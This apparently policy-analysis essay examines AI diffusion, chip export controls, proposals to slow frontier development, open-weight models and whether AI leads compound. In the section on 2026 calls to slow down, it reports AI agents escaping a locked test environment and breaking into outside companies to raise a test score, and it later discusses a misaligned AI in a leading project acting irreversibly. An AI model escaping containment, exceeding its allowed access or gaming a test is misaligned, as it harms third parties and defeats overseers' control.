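The rule may not last. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, though the bureau normally writes such rules. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, took this to mean that the Commerce Department, which includes the bureau, had resisted the rule to the end. A plan that needs years of steady enforcement can't rely much on a policy that the responsible department dislikes and that has changed direction several times in two years.

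### How many chips does China have?

Epoch AI's figures imply that by the end of 2025 China had legally bought or made the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s. Adding smuggled chips brings the total to nearly 1.9 million, or about 9% of the world's supply. (Epoch AI elsewhere estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5%, which presumably leaves out most smuggled chips.) ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and estimates 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million, so China's AI developers and all other Chinese users of AI chips together had only slightly more compute within the country than one American company.

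China's own chip production is growing. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. That would be enough for tens of millions of Huawei's AI processors a year if SMIC made nothing else. But each processor also needs fast memory, and China has trouble making enough of it. CEIAS, a European research institute, estimates that China is three to five years behind TSMC in manufacturing processors, and that China's leading memory company is three to four years behind the world leaders.

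TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that Chinese companies will supply nearly 90% of the country's high-end AI chips in 2026. That share is weak evidence that China has enough of them, since domestic companies can win most of a market simply because imports have stopped.

### How much time can chip controls buy?

If Chinese developers would have twice as much compute without the controls, then by the lag formula the controls add ln(2)/ln(g) years to their lag, or about four months if g is 9 and two months if g is 50. In recent measurements, the best Chinese models are roughly three to eight months behind the best American ones. The controls may therefore account for a good part of the American lead, even though they have not stopped Chinese developers from building advanced models.

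Each further halving adds the same few months to the lag. If Chinese compute also grows more slowly than American compute from now on, the lag will keep widening. Heim and Huang expected something like this as the older data centres became obsolete, but smuggling and renting have postponed it. The November rule will allow a better test of their argument if the government enforces it.

Export controls don't slow a developer with legal access to chips. If the leading American company paused, the second could keep advancing, which limits how long the first can pause. Reporting thresholds and know-your-customer rules would at least let a government learn what the second company was training, and they work best on the very largest runs.

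How long chip controls remain useful therefore depends on their purpose. A government can probably use them to identify nearly everyone capable of training a frontier model for as long as such training needs very large clusters and only a few companies make the best chips. Given how far China currently trails TSMC, that probably means until around 2030. Controls can also delay others from acquiring a particular dangerous ability, but the table suggests that the compute needed for it falls tenfold in one to two years, and a single open release would end the delay immediately. Heim and Huang advise using the delay to build defences against the ability.

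## Can a few developers or governments still agree to slow down?

The leading developers, or their governments, could also agree to slow down. How many have to join depends on the agreement's purpose.

### Who has to join?

An agreement to slow the frontier needs only the developers who could take the lead while it lasts. Suppose every leading American company joins, and the nearest outsider is a Chinese company L months behind. If the members cut their speed to a fraction f of normal and the outsider keeps going, it draws level after T months:

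T = fT + L, so T = L/(1 − f)

If the follower left out of an agreement is eight months behind (L = 8), the members can stop completely for eight months or progress at half speed for 16 before it catches up. Both options delay their progress by eight months, because slowing to a fraction f of normal speed for T months causes a delay of T − fT, which equals L when the follower catches up. The agreement can therefore delay progress by at most the follower's lag, unless the follower depends on copying the members and slows down with them.

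An agreement to keep a known dangerous ability out of circulation needs far more than a few members, because a single outsider can undo it by publishing a model, even one that is a year behind. The number of members needed also grows as training gets cheaper.

### Promises since 2023

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous abilities before release and protect unreleased weights. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to define what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. But each company chose its own limits, and nobody could penalise a company that ignored them.

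Anthropic made a similar promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, saying it would pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It now separates the precautions it will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take.

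The argument that close competition justifies withdrawing a promise to stop is plausible, but accepting it makes such promises much less useful. A promise to stop matters most when a developer has the most to lose by stopping, which is when competitors are close behind. If the developer can withdraw the promise then, outsiders can't rely on it in the situation it was written for.

The latest set of promises is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and mentions possible future laws only vaguely. The companies agreed to police themselves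 and continue development. That same day, The New York Times reported the kind of failure self-policing is supposed to prevent, saying that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked test environment and broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI disclosed the hacking on 21 July. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training. He later said developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

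A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, including Amodei's, and some came from smaller laboratories such as Thinking Machines, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 by 2 August.

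The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, defends this approach, arguing that companies and governments that wait until they need to coordinate will be too late. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, but only for "some point in the future". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, saw more urgency. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes him as believing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers agreed on shared safety standards.

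In his September essay, Amodei turned the idea into a plan. He wanted every frontier company to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Without that, no company could be sure the others were keeping an agreement. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. They would need government help, because competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back their products. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

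In November he outlined legislation for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that these companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. The government or licensed testers could block a release, or even internal training. A company whose model passed certain levels of ability could not continue unless it improved safety and security to match. The most novel proposal would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.

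Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. That is much less than the extra year or two Amodei wanted, but far more than Anthropic can achieve alone with its 14-day wait. Amodei thinks American companies can lead Chinese ones by 6 to 12 months, and the delay would take up between a third and two thirds of that. If he is right, the United States could impose the wait on its own companies without a treaty and still be ahead, but by the shortest recent measurements of the lead, the delay would use up all of it.

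### Who backed Amodei, and who objected

*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Altman and Demis Hassabis supported Amodei's September proposal, and that Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement. So the heads of most of the leading American developers were at least willing to talk about slowing down together. Trump made the most important objection, calling the danger "a hoax" and saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, also dismissed the risks as overblown.

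David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that the leaders wanted rules that would hold back newer competitors. He added that a company frightened by its own unreleased models could slow down without anyone's permission, and had a selfish reason to, because it might have to pay for the damage its products caused. This is a good argument for caution about one's own model, but it doesn't address the danger that a competitor will build the same thing a few months later. Each company may prefer that everyone slows down, but would rather keep going if the others do.

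In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed to slow the race down. That is a reason for elected governments to set the limits, and Amodei's November proposals would give them more power to do so.

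Häggström thinks even the strongest of these proposals is far too weak. In September he compared the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his analogy, Amodei had advised the driver to slow to 50 km/h, when the only safe thing was to stop. After reading the November essay, Häggström changed the advised speed from 50 to 85 km/h.

The American government could stop one of the leading developers. In June 2026 it used export-control law to ban Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks, because it feared that users could get around the safeguards against hacking. Officials had only a few companies to deal with and knew which ones they were, but the president did not want a slowdown.

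### The problem of China

Amodei accepts that a follower outside an agreement limits how much its members can slow down. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei's September essay says that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He fears that if they slow down more than that, China could dominate them militarily, for example with AI-run drones.

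Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei never explains how a better model would lead to military domination. Someone still has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the soldiers who use the drones. A large American lead could also be dangerous. If China's leaders believed that American companies were about to gain a lasting advantage, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American AI effort. If Bauschard is right that small leads matter little, democracies could slow down by somewhat more than L without disaster. That argument gets weaker as AI does more of the research, because a small lead could then grow quickly.

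The other possibility is to include China. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal for the United States, China and other major powers to agree to a "verified slowdown", so that companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Lifland wants the United States to pause first. If negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, Lifland would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

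The US and Chinese governments have made a little progress. During President Xi's state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline might stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't slow anyone's AI development. *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2 October 2026) reported that Trump had turned down wider cooperation despite the progress at the summit.

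Britain is trying a larger forum, the G20. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, are both members. The announced subjects don't include a limit on speed, but governments that had already accepted disclosure and independent checks would find it easier to verify one later.

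### Merging the leaders

If American companies can't agree to slow down together, their government could combine them into a single project. The research organisation Forethought considered this in *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024). A single project would have no American competitor two months behind it, so it could use its entire lead over China to work on safety. It might lengthen that lead by pooling the companies' chips, or shorten it by losing the pressure of competition or provoking China into a larger effort. The effect on security is just as uncertain. A government can protect one organisation more easily than five, but a thief who got in would find everything in one place.

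A merger gives companies no more time before outsiders catch up than an agreement among them would, unless pooling their resources lengthens their lead. Its main advantage is that it removes the risk of a member quietly breaking an agreement. In the 2013 race model, a team with no competitors has no reason to cut its precautions.

That model leaves out what the winner does with the AI. At present, customers and employees who distrust one company can go to another, and outside researchers can compare several companies' models. If there were only one project, whoever controlled it would have far more capable AI than anyone else in the West, and few outsiders could notice abuse. OpenAI's founders wanted to prevent this kind of concentration. Forethought was very unsure whether merging the projects would be better overall, but leaned against it, mainly because of the danger of concentrated power.

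### The dispute over Kimi K3

The leading companies found it harder to agree about the developers behind them than about slowing themselves down. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, and the next day Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that Moonshot had built a sophisticated system for copying Anthropic's Fable model without being caught.

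Fedasiuk describes two camps in Washington. One wanted to restrict or ban Chinese models because of security risks and the alleged theft. The other consisted largely of software engineers who had come to rely on those models and thought restrictions would cost too much. Huang said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that are cheaper than American ones.

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers that week about powerful open-weight models. Days later, OpenAI joined Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Google in signing a letter that urged the government not to restrict such models (Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) lists the signers). Anthropic did not sign. More than 50 technology companies backed the letter, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting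 Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026). The Next Web reports that Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI, said who hadn't signed was far more interesting than who had.

Amodei replied on 27 July, in a statement for Anthropic, that the company had never advocated a ban. He thought a ban would address neither of the dangers that worried him most. The first was that an authoritarian government might secretly train a powerful model and give it only to its army and security services. Stopping American businesses from downloading other Chinese models would not prevent this. The second was that someone might use an open model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon, but such people were unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban would not stop them. He thought it would mostly protect American AI companies from competition.

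He proposed tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He admitted that even the Chinese government would have to take part for the tests to work, so his own alternative to a ban needs every capable developer to join.

No general ban followed. By early August the Trump administration was supporting open-source software while trying to punish covert copying of American models. This is probably better than a ban, which would have burdened honest users and added very little safety, but it leaves the American government with no direct control over what the best followers release.

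### Using the time to adapt

If nobody can keep an ability from spreading, people can use the time before it spreads to prepare. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The buffer begins when a leading developer first reaches a dangerous ability and ends when the ability becomes cheap and widely available. Toner argued that trying to prevent the spread permanently would require increasingly intrusive controls as costs fell, because more people could train such a model.

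*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) describes what the preparation might consist of. Some measures make harmful use less likely, others defend against it when it happens, and others limit the damage afterwards. If AI can break into computers, for instance, the police can pursue people who sell attacks, software makers can repair flaws, and a hospital can keep backups that let it reopen the next day.

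Anthropic's handling of Mythos is the clearest attempt so far to use a buffer deliberately. Anthropic said the model was too powerful and dangerous for the public, according to a CBS News clip in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. Through Project Glasswing, it instead gave vetted organisations early use of its hacking-capable models, but not the weights, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, using its models for much of the search. In November it paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better software for detecting misuse.

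How much this helps depends on how quickly people install the repairs. Open-weight models trail the leaders at hacking by about four to seven months. Suppose defenders get a six-month head start and need two months to find the flaws and write the repairs. Owners then have four months to install them before the ability becomes public. If they update half of the remaining vulnerable machines every month, about 6% are still vulnerable at the end of that time. If it takes a year to update half of them, as it might with factory equipment or medical devices, about 79% are still vulnerable.

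Restricted release also requires someone to choose who gets access, and they may leave out a small company or a poor country's power grid operator. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's worries about hacking credible, but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers from getting advanced abilities. It thinks institutions will have to adapt to widely available powerful AI. Each new model also starts another buffer period, so defenders have to repeat much of their work every few months.

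### When defence takes longer than the buffer

Adapting is easier in software, because a programmer can write a fix in days and send it to millions of machines. Amodei doubts that biology will be like this. He disputes the industry letter's claim that wide access to AI helps defenders more than attackers, and worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. He thinks defending against such a weapon would take years even in the best case, and gives the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid vaccines.

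A buffer of six months is too short for that kind of defence, but some measures don't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders and customers. Governments can stockpile protective masks and monitor sewage for unfamiliar viruses. These measures can begin before any model has the dangerous ability, so the time to prepare is much longer than the buffer.

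These measures would reduce the danger without removing it, so every developer able to build a model with the most dangerous biological abilities, including those in China, would still have to hold it back for much longer than Anthropic held back Mythos. Amodei thinks limited cooperation on this may be possible, because an engineered pandemic would threaten China too. There may not be much time to arrange it, since in Meta's April tests an open model was already slightly better than Muse Spark at the hardest steps in making biological weapons.

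## Did diffusion refute the assumption or only weaken it?

People who follow AI closely have drawn three different conclusions from the spread of language models.

Some think diffusion has refuted the few-projects assumption. They argue that technological leads always erode, as Britain's did in machinery and America's did in semiconductors. They expect other AI projects to always be only slightly behind the leader, and able to join forces against it if it threatens them. They also think governments can do little to prevent this. Nathan Lambert, whose own position is more moderate, argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that bans on powerful open models are impossible in practice. Training a model close to the frontier costs little compared with running one at large scale, so if America bans such models, another country will eventually train and release one. People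 who think the assumption has been refuted want strategists to plan for many actors.

Others think diffusion has only weakened the assumption. A few companies still reach each new level of ability first, but they have lost most of the lead they once expected to have, and others soon match the abilities they release. Strategists can still focus on those companies when a danger will appear first at the frontier, but they should expect others to have the same ability within a year.

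A third group thinks diffusion has only postponed what Bostrom described. His argument for a widening lead applied to the time after AI takes over most of the work of improving AI, and until recently people did nearly all of that work. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI improves itself without people, less than a year away. The company with the best AI would then also have the best automated researchers, and a small lead could become a large one.

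These positions are compatible with the lags of roughly three to eight months that most researchers measured in 2026, but they predict different trends. If the assumption is refuted, lags should stay short or shrink. If it is only weakened, they should stay about the same. If it is postponed, they should grow, perhaps suddenly.

### Do leads compound?

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a single project could win even if progress is gradual and widely shared. He accepted Paul Christiano's expectation of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Even then, he put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

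Kokotajlo compared the military strength of countries on the chess rating scale, where a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He claimed that, several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country was at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He reasoned that if a 30-year lead was decisive then, a three-year lead would be enough with progress 10 times as fast, and a 0.3-year lead with progress 100 times as fast.

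A project can get that far ahead without producing more ideas than the rest of the world combined. In Kokotajlo's simple model, each project publishes or hoards its innovations, and it can use its own hoard plus everything published. Suppose the world publishes 100 useful ideas a year, the leader hoards 12 and the second project hoards 10. After five years the leader has 560 ideas to work with and the second project has 550. The leader's advantage grows by two ideas a year, although it is still less than 2%. It grows faster if having more ideas also speeds up research.

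The argument fails if leaks speed up as much as everything else. A lead worth 30 years of the Industrial Revolution would then be as hard to build as it was at the time, when no country managed it. Britain tried to stop the export of its early industrial technology, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Kokotajlo thought an AI project could keep secrets much better than an economy can, and that spying would speed up only a little because it depends on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to build a bomb.

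Distillation makes this less convincing, because it spreads abilities through the product that the leader sells and is mostly automated. Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" at some point, hoarding their innovations and living on money from investors, parent companies or governments for perhaps five years. That now looks expensive. The $81 billion that Anthropic raised in November 2026 would cover about two years of compute and infrastructure at its recent rate of spending, or about one year if spending keeps growing fourfold annually. A company that stopped selling would also lose revenue, while its competitors kept using theirs to buy chips. A government could support such a project for longer, since it can tax the rest of the economy.

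The leads may also be too short. In Kokotajlo's scenario, a one-year lead narrows to six months, which he says is worth 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but his multipliers give only 5 to 50 years. For a six-month lead to be worth 30 years, progress would have to be at least 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. For a two-month lead, the recent gap between the top companies, it would have to be 180 times as fast.

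The best evidence on leaks would be a record of how long unpublished methods take to reach followers. DeepSeek matched o1 four months after OpenAI announced it. If later methods of similar difficulty take one month, leaks are keeping up with research, but if they take a year, keeping methods secret has started to work. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison, because companies don't say when they first used a method.

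### RAND's model of economic dominance

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks when a whole economy's lead in AI would keep growing. He defines a decisive economic advantage as one in which the leader's gains produce further gains until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

His model has two blocs of countries and tracks the gaps between them in technology, in deployment (how much of the economy's work AI does) and in hardware. When chips are plentiful and any initial head start has faded, the technology gap x and the deployment gap z change as follows:

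dx/dt = ax + βz

dz/dt = ρx + bz

Here a and b are the rates at which each gap grows or shrinks by itself, and they are negative if imitation closes the gaps. β is how much the leader learns from using AI widely, and ρ is how much deployment increases as technology improves. The blocs converge only if a + b is negative and ab is greater than βρ.

Suppose a and b are both −0.2, so that each gap would halve in about three and a half years if nothing else affected it. Then ab is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is below ab, and the blocs converge. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09, which is above ab, and the gaps widen even though the technology keeps spreading to the follower.

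Sytsma calls this second case a flywheel. There are two other routes to dominance. In an intelligence explosion, *a* is positive because better AI speeds up AI research by more than imitation can offset. In a hardware moat, the leader spends its extra income on chips, uses them to deploy more AI, learns from the deployment and earns still more.

He ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen parameters. About a fifth converged. In about half, the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. That share ranged from 39% to 62%, depending on how long the initial head start lasted and how quickly investment responded to it. Starting from equal incomes, a 100-fold gap after 20 years requires the leader's income per person to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year.

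These percentages depend heavily on the range assumed for the parameter *a*. Sytsma drew it evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so in about five-eighths of the runs a technology lead grew by itself from the beginning. About 78% of those runs reached the 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. The upper limit of 0.5 assumes that the leader keeps a quarter of its software speed-up after others have imitated what they can. If it kept none, there would be no intelligence explosion in the model. People who disagree about diffusion are arguing about how much the leader keeps, so the simulations can't settle their disagreement.

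The model does show that a follower could match the leader's AI and still fall behind economically. In a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma points out that efficiency gains like DeepSeek's can close a gap in capabilities without closing the gaps in deployment and infrastructure. Some evidence suggests that leading companies are reinvesting their gains as the model describes. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. More revenue buys more compute, but Todd also notes that competition from open models pushes prices down, so diffusion leaves the leaders less to reinvest.

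Followers would need to recognise early which mechanism is at work. Sytsma simulated a follower that waits until the leader is five times as rich and then tries to restrict its research, chips and deployment. The strongest version prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of the cases with one. The simulation leaves out alliances and military power, and assumes AI can completely replace human workers. Even so, its results suggest tracking the leaders' share of chips and revenue as well as the gap between models. If that share keeps rising for several years while followers' models stay close behind, economic leads are compounding even though the technology gap is not widening.

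### Is AI-driven research widening the gap?

If AI has begun to speed up AI research, the leading companies should notice first. The most detailed evidence so far is METR's eleven-week investigation of Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main result. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

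METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

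The estimate of 1.9 is fragile. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Neither explanation requires Anthropic to be pulling away from its competitors. Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise the old rate of progress.

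A company can also speed up without increasing its lead, if its followers speed up too. The table shows a follower's lag after a year at three follower speeds, assuming that it starts six months behind the leader and that the leader then improves 1.9 times as fast as before.

| Follower's new speed | Age of the leader's model that it has just matched | Time it needs to match the leader's newest model |
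|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 9 months | 17 months |
| 1.4 times as fast | 6 months | 9 months |
| 1.9 times as fast | 3 months | 3 months |

In the middle row, the age of the matched model has hardly changed, so most published measurements would not show that the follower is losing ground. In the bottom row, the lag has halved although the difference in ability is unchanged. A shorter lag is therefore weaker evidence of convergence than it looks. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the public frontier when its weights came out in November 2026, which is much closer to the bottom row than to the top. Including leaders' unreleased models could change that comparison substantially.

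The loss figures that OpenAI published are harder to interpret. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to them, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, offers a simpler explanation than AI-driven research, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then fixed the problem. It could then apply two years of its staff's research all at once and use the chips it had accumulated in the meantime. If that is right, much of the fast decline is a one-off.

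General measures of ability don't show the same sudden change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers hypothesize this is because models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers.

Lambert's observations are the main evidence on the other side. In May 2026 he wrote that he was surprised the best closed models had not moved further ahead of open ones, given how much more compute the closed models' developers had for training and research. This particularly surprised him from the second half of 2025 onwards. METR dates Anthropic's acceleration from October 2025, so open models kept pace for at least the first six months of that acceleration.

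Lambert still expects American closed models to pull clearly ahead, for reasons that have little to do with automated research. Developers increasingly improve their models by reinforcement learning on the kinds of tasks people do at work. Anthropic and OpenAI can observe many such tasks because customers use their programming tools every day, and a follower can't download that experience. Lambert also expects Chinese developers to run short of money first, possibly by the end of 2026, and thinks this would affect their models three to nine months later. If the shortage began in December 2026, Chinese models should start to fall behind between March and September 2027.

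A METR-style investigation at Moonshot or DeepSeek would be more informative than another study of a leader. If Anthropic and Moonshot are both improving at twice their old rates, AI-driven research isn't yet separating them. If Anthropic's rate has doubled but Moonshot's has risen only slightly, the gap is widening, regardless of the public rankings.

### When do a few months matter?

For ordinary products, a lead of a few months matters mainly to the sellers. The leader earns more during those months, but a company that uses AI to sort invoices loses little by waiting four months to switch to an open model that does the job more cheaply. Lambert expects open models to take a growing share of such repetitive work.

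Some capabilities can cause serious harm as soon as anyone has them. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' computers during a test, and how far behind OpenAI's competitors were made no difference. Kokotajlo was less worried about a company conquering the world than about a misaligned AI inside the leading project doing so. A lead of months is enough for that if the AI can do something irreversible before anyone else has a system capable of stopping it. In that case, who reaches the frontier first matters far more than how many others arrive in the following year.

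Faster progress makes a lead of the same length more dangerous. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, while people and institutions keep working at roughly their present speed. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. A six-month lead during such a decade would contain five years of technological progress at the historical pace, but parliaments would meet no more often than they do now. Defences that AI can speed up, such as finding flaws in software, would suffer less.

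There is little direct evidence, because no developer has tried to turn a lead into lasting power. The nearest case is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff could use for several months before any open model matched it. Anthropic used its hacking-capable models for defence, but an attacker with the same head start could have done a lot of damage. The damage might not have given the attacker a lasting advantage, though, since the victims could have repaired their systems and soon had similar models.

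Researchers could run exercises to test whether a lead of a few months matters in hacking. One team would attack a realistic network with the newest model, while another defended it with the best model from four or eight months earlier. If the attackers won only slightly more often than they did against defenders with an equal model, the lead wouldn't matter much. AISI's simulated company networks would be a good place to try this, although they have so far had no defenders. There is no comparably safe way to test biological weapons, so people will have to judge that danger from much less evidence.

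### Will followers keep publishing and leaders keep selling?

Much of the diffusion since 2023 has depended on business decisions that companies could reverse. Trailing companies published their models' weights, and leading companies sold access to models that others could distill.

Open releases now come from more companies than they used to. A timeline in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) lists eight key open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, which came from three developers: Meta, the French company Mistral and DeepSeek. The six it lists for 2025 came from six different developers, including OpenAI. The public will keep getting new open models as long as one of them keeps publishing. This favours the view that diffusion refuted the assumption, unless the developers all stop for the same reason.

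The most likely common reason is money. Lambert sees the competition between open and closed models as largely a test of which can stay funded longer. As Chinese developers find paying customers, they have more to lose by giving weights away, and American developers have relied heavily on Nvidia. After Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, predicted that the company's lavish funding for open models would very likely end. Nvidia still has a reason to support them, because it doesn't want to depend on a few huge customers that could design their own chips. Lambert also expects governments and other institutions that fear dependence on single companies to find new ways to fund open models.

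If followers stopped publishing their models, the public would fall further behind, but the number of companies near the frontier would stay the same. A leader worried about a close competitor would gain almost nothing. Release dates alone therefore can't show whether the assumption is becoming more accurate again. It would help to know whether a follower keeps up with the frontier after closing its models, as Meta roughly did with Muse Spark.

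Leading companies have become somewhat more secretive, as Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos and on Claude's full reasoning show, but they still sell access to very capable models because they need the revenue. That could change if AI research becomes valuable enough. A company that is short of chips has to choose between serving customers and running more AI researchers. If it starts choosing the researchers, its best models may stay inside the company for a long time. This would be strong evidence that diffusion had only delayed the point at which only a few projects matter.

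Cooperation on safety, however, can lead projects to share information despite competition. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's loss figures even though they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". He thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify this. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss figures.

Lambert doubts that changes in distillation will determine which models are ahead. The defences Anthropic introduced in autumn 2026 should help test this, because followers' models from 2027 will have had less of Claude's reasoning to learn from. Z.ai's delay with GLM-5.5 fits the idea that distillation mattered, but it is a single case. Comparing skills would reveal more, because distillation helps more with programming than with factual knowledge. If several followers fall behind at programming but keep up in factual knowledge,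 they probably relied heavily on the leaders' outputs. If they fall behind in both, a shortage of chips or money is a more likely cause.
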